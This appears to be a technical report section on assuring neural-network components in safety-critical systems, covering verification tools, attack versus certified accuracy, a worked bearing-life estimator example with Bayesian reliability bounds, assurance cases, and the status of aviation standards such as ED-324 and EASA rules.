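The tools have improved slowly. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools working on the same 12 benchmarks that were used in 2026. The four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as before, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. Changing the controller can help more than changing the tool. On a navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained to be robust over sets of inputs.

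### Image classifiers

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a classifier gets right and that an attack fails to make it misclassify. It is an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound if the verifier is sound. The gap between the two is the share of images whose robustness remains unknown.

For the six certified classifiers described earlier, this gap is the share of timeouts, between 1.3% and 14.3%. It can be larger for networks trained in other ways. On 200 CIFAR-100 images at the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 127 robust, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 unsettled, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 38.5 points for the vision transformers. Both benchmarks leave out the easiest images.

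A small gap doesn't mean that a network is good. The CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for changes of up to 8/255 have a gap of only 1.3 points, but the attack changes their answer from right to wrong on about one image in five.

Better attacks and verifiers can both narrow the gap. In 2026, on SoundnessBench's 60 queries with hidden counterexamples, the baseline tool SuperSimple found no counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 45. A network that survives a weak attack may therefore be far from robust. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared verifiers on 79 classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No verifier was best on every problem, so running several can decide images that one would leave undecided.

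| Case and question | Proof | Simulation or attack | What proof missed | What simulation or attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: is each decision sensible? | 139 of 186 properties hold; at most 116 seconds each in 2026 | Found the fault behind property 8 | Later decisions and the aircraft's motion | Whether a property holds for every input |
| ACAS Xu: do the aircraft stay apart? | Near collisions found in under a minute; rounded system safe at 1,000 ft/s or more, proved in 32 minutes | About 1.5 near collisions per 10,000 realistic encounters, from 10 million runs | How often failures occur; sensor noise and pilot delay | Near collisions at high speed |
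| TaxiNet: does the aircraft follow the centreline? | Closed-loop analysis with four inputs | Failures found in X-Plane, some removed by retraining | Images that the generator cannot draw | Conditions that the search did not try |
| Spacecraft docking: does it keep to its speed limit? | No proof for the full starting set | No violation seen | Whether the controller is safe | Whether every starting state is safe |
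| CIFAR-10, changes up to 2/255, normal network: is the answer stable? | 66.0% of images proved | 72.6% of images not broken | Robust images among the unsettled 6.6% | Breakable images among the unsettled 6.6% |

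## Choosing evidence for each requirement and arguing from it

The team can fill in the last column of the bearing estimator's matrix, "Kind of evidence", by asking six questions about each requirement.

1. Does ordinary code meet the requirement? If so, engineers trace and test it in the conventional way.
2. Can somebody write it as a property? Both the input set and the output limit have to refer to values that the network reads or produces. Otherwise the evidence has to come from tests on labelled data.
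3. Does the claim concern the component or the closed loop? Verifiers proved many properties of ACAS Xu's single decisions while near collisions remained possible. A closed-loop claim needs simulation, or a proof about a model of the machine if a few numbers describe its state.
4. Does the requirement set a rate or an absolute bound? An absolute bound calls for a proof. A rate calls for tests or simulation, unless the team can prove that the failure is impossible.
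5. Is the input set low-dimensional or local? If so, a verifier may cover all of it. If not, the team can prove the property around sampled points and treat the results as a sample.
6. Can the team afford the evidence? Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours, as Pai notes, and by the 3/n rule about 3,000 failure-free hours support that. The lane-keeping target needed 300 million. For a proof, running the bounding step once gives an early idea of the difficulty.

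If no affordable evidence remains, the team has to change the requirement, the ODD or the design. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a precedent from the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in the main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Tests after licensing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

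### The bearing matrix, filled in

R1 needs two rows, because the team has no data for cell K6, which covers bearings near failure during a climb.

| Row | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| R1 in K1–K5: 95% of estimates within 20 hours | statistical test | the target, once each cell has its own result |
| R1 in K6 | none | nothing |
| R2: small changes move the estimate by at most 10 hours | 91 local proofs, 3 counterexamples | the requirement is not met |
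| R3: more wear never raises the estimate | 97 local proofs, treated as a sample | the property holds around most points like these |
| R4: at most 50 hours in the near-failure range | proof over the whole input set | the limit, for the real-number network |
| R5: no estimate if a sensor is silent | unit test of ordinary code | the cases tested |
| 200 test-rig windows | none, since there is no requirement | nothing until the team justifies or removes them |

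R1 fails the second question. A property would need a formula for the bearing's true remaining life, and the team is training a network because it has no such formula. Passing the test in each cell is harder than the overall result of 96.2% suggests. With about 100 test windows in K3, the team can claim 95% accuracy at 95% confidence only if at most one estimate is wrong, even if the windows are independent.

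R3 combines the two methods, since each of its 97 successes is a proof about a randomly chosen point. If the three timeouts count as failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the property holds around at least 92% of points from the same source. This again requires the points to be independent, and several windows from one bearing are not independent.

Neither method helps with R1 in K6, since there is no formula to prove and no recordings to test with. The simplest remedy is to stop making estimates from climb data. Maintenance staff read the estimates on the ground, so a reading from the cruise a few minutes later is just as useful to them. The team removes K4 to K6 from the ODD and adds a requirement that the system ignore windows recorded outside the cruise. Ordinary code can meet that requirement, provided the flight phase is recorded correctly. R4 also no longer depends on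 the assumption that its near-failure range is right for a climb.

### Adding test results to a proof

Suppose a proof and other analysis make a team believe, with probability t, that a component never fails. The team then tests it on n demands (occasions on which it has to work) and sees no failure. The team can calculate how likely the component is to fail on the next demand without knowing how bad any faults would be.

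Let q be the probability that a faulty component fails on any one demand. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, while a fault-free component always passes. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure probability after the tests is

(1 − t) q(1 − q)ⁿ / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is at least t, so the whole expression is at most (1 − t)/t times q(1 − q)ⁿ. If q is large, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if q is tiny, the fault seldom matters. The worst value lies in between. Setting the derivative of q(1 − q)ⁿ to zero gives q = 1/(n + 1), where the product is slightly below 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Therefore

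expected failure probability ≤ (1 − t)/(t e n)

The bound also holds if the team considers many values of q possible, because an average of q(1 − q)ⁿ can't exceed its maximum.

| Belief t that the component never fails | No tests | 1,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

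For t = 0.9 and 1,000 demands, Bishop and colleagues calculate 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ with the full denominator, so the simplified formula is a close approximation. The first column shows how weak the belief is without tests, since a faulty component might fail every time. Tests without a prior belief give only a confidence bound, such as 3/n, not an expected failure probability.

A claim about a whole service life needs a separate calculation. If we have 0.9 confidence that a component never fails, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least 90%. Treating 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ as the true failure probability would instead put its chance of surviving a million demands at about 2%. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) find that with the same 0.9 confidence, a year without failures raises the worst-case chance of another such year to over 95%.

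This may be how aviation certification already works. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that an aircraft type may make a billion flights but perhaps only a thousand test flights before approval. They suggest that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months of a small fleet, and that experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six. They present this as a theory and propose experiments to test it. For a learned component, the team would also have to judge t again after each retraining.

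### Where the belief comes from

No experiment measures t. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn whether one of them was free of faults. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a given set of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the faults those objectives address. The answers would still be judgements, but an assessor could compare them.

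A proof of one property supports t only in part. The proof of R4 says nothing about whether the estimates for healthy bearings are accurate, so it can't justify a belief that the estimator never fails in any way. The team can narrow the definition of failure to an estimate above 50 hours for a bearing that is near failure. Even then, some doubts remain. Suppose the team judges that there is

- a 2% chance that the query or the verifier is wrong,
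- a 2% chance that the deployed estimator differs too much from the network in the proof,
- a 6% chance that some bearings near failure give readings outside the stated range.

These doubts add up to 10%, so t is at least 0.9 whether or not they are independent. A better verifier could reduce only the first doubt, and the largest is about bearings.

The choice of demand matters just as much. For R4, a demand is one bearing approaching failure. If the 400 windows in K3 come from two bearings, n is 2 and the bound is about 2%. An engineer who set n to 400 would get a bound of 0.01%, which is 200 times too low.

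The formula is useless for R1, because the estimator has already missed the 20-hour limit 76 times, which makes t zero. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) start instead from a belief that the error rate is below some limit ε. They picture the inputs as a line, with a proved robust interval around each known point. The error rate is at most the share of the line left uncovered, provided that the network is right at the known points, the right answer stays the same throughout each interval, and inputs fall evenly along the line. An assessor then has to decide how far to trust the verifier and those conditions.

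Tests can strengthen a belief of this kind, but only up to a point. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the lowest failure probability the expert can safely use in a wider safety calculation is 1.05 × 10⁻². Fifty failure-free demands reduce this to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, but further successes never bring it below 5 × 10⁻⁴. It is also hard to get a useful ε from local proofs when there are many input variables. A box that covers a fifth of the range of each of 100 variables fills about 10⁻⁷⁰ of the input space.

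All these calculations assume independent demands. Zhao and colleagues thought in 2020 that dependence would make little difference when failures are rare, but called for more research. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite later work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the assessor rules out a fault-free system, a very long run of successes can reduce confidence in a bound, because it is evidence that the tests merely repeat one another. This can't happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system being fault-free.

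### Writing the argument down

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a top claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one directly. For R4, the top claim could be that a bearing near failure never gets an estimate above 50 hours. Three smaller claims together imply it, if the team has the verifier prove an upper bound of 49.9 hours to leave a margin for rounding.

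| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| For all readings in the range, the real-number network's estimate is at most 49.9 hours | verifier's proof | Input set: the query states the range correctly, and the verifier is sound |
| Bearings near failure give readings in the range | recorded windows and simulated wear | Simulator: its wear model fits the bearings in service |
| The deployed estimate differs by at most 0.1 hours | tests on the target computer | Deployment: no untested input causes a larger shift, and the software stays the same |

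*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, favours arguments of this kind, in which the top claim follows by logic and the doubts concern the evidence. It also requires the team to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and the team's responses to them. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false. For example, a bearing might fail soon after an estimate of 80 hours. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the support for a claim. If all the K3 windows turned out to come from two bearings, for instance, the second claim might still be true, but the recordings would barely support it.

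Suppose the team answers that defeater with 10,000 simulated wear histories, none of which produces a bad estimate. If engineers tuned the wear model to the same two bearings that gave them the near-failure range, the proof and the simulations could both fail to cover a bearing that wears differently.

Suppose the proof and the simulation each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their misses were independent, both would miss it in one case in 400. If four of those five percentage points come from the shared wear data, both miss it in about one case in 25. The shared data can also make the Bayesian bound too low. If one bearing in 1,000 wears in a way that neither the range nor the simulator includes, the estimator could fail on all such bearings. Its failure probability would then be 10⁻³, about 250 times the bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ that the team would have calculated.

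The remedy is to compare the assumptions behind any two items of evidence that the argument treats as independent. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. For the bearing, that team should run some bearings from another batch until they fail. The same report warns that nobody can check some assumptions before deployment, such as whether the new inputs used in testing represent those the component will meet. Somebody must be responsible for checking each of these assumptions in service.

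According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, and John Rushby have since argued that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. The bearing example supports this view, because a safety file that gives only the figure of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ doesn't show the two bearings that the figure depends on.

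### What authorities ask for

EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International are still writing the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983. Their 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December. The standard had not been published by 5 December, and its supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

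EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA describes its proposal NPA 2025-07 as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA handles applications case by case, using the objectives in its concept papers.

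According to the ED-324 slides, the low-level design of a learned model "is not directly traceable to functional needs", and the draft relies instead on requirements for performance, data quality and process. For traceability, EASA relies on the lineage records described earlier. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in its roadmap, still expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements. For road vehicles, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 makes managing data throughout its life part of safety assurance.

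Formal evidence is less established as a means of compliance. EASA and Collins studied formal methods for learning assurance in the ForMuLA project, which reported in 2023. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still listed formal analysis of networks among the methods that EASA was exploring as acceptable means of compliance. One objective in the concept papers is to quantify a limit on how much performance may drop on new data. To meet it, applicants typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness proofs. An applicant can therefore offer the proof of R4 as supporting evidence but shouldn't expect it to replace test results.

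Testing is the most firmly established form of evidence. EASA wants performance measured on independent data that reflects operating conditions, and the ED-324 slides describe a "performance-based approach". The National Academies, which advise but don't regulate, want engineers to verify the required performance separately in each scenario. The UN and European Union rules for automated vehicles contain the most explicit demands for simulation and also require evidence that the simulator is credible.

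ED-324 stops at level C, so it would not cover the runway alignment system, which is at level A, or many of the other functions that would benefit most from proof.

### Leaning on proof or on tests

Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions in the debate over critical software. The "statistical" position is that claims of reliability need statistical support from realistic tests or operation, while the "perfectionist" position is that they need convincing signs that the software has no defects.

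The best argument for proof is that it doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs. In the simulation example, one more percentage point of driving in fog almost doubled a car's failure rate. A proof that covers both fog and clear weather would hold for any mix of the two. Proof can also cover dangerous situations that nobody has recorded, and it is often the only evidence that could support a limit as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

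A proof, however, covers only what somebody managed to specify. Testing can reveal faults that nobody thought of in the sensor, the network or the surrounding code. Strigini and Povyakalo add that there is no scientific basis for inferring a failure rate directly from good development practice, so somebody has to observe the system working. But *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that requirements-based testing of deep networks remains largely unexplored and that measures of test adequacy are still missing.

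For camera networks, the argument has to rest mainly on tests, because the most important requirements can't be written as properties. For components with a few physical inputs, a team can choose how much to rely on proof and how much on tests, and the Bayesian bound can help it decide where to spend its money. Doubling the number of failure-free demands halves the bound, and halving the doubt 1 − t roughly halves it too. If the team for R4 has seen only two bearings fail, running two more to failure would lower the bound about as much as halving its doubt about the proof, the deployed software and the near-failure range. Those two bearings would also test the near-failure range, which accounts for most of the doubt.
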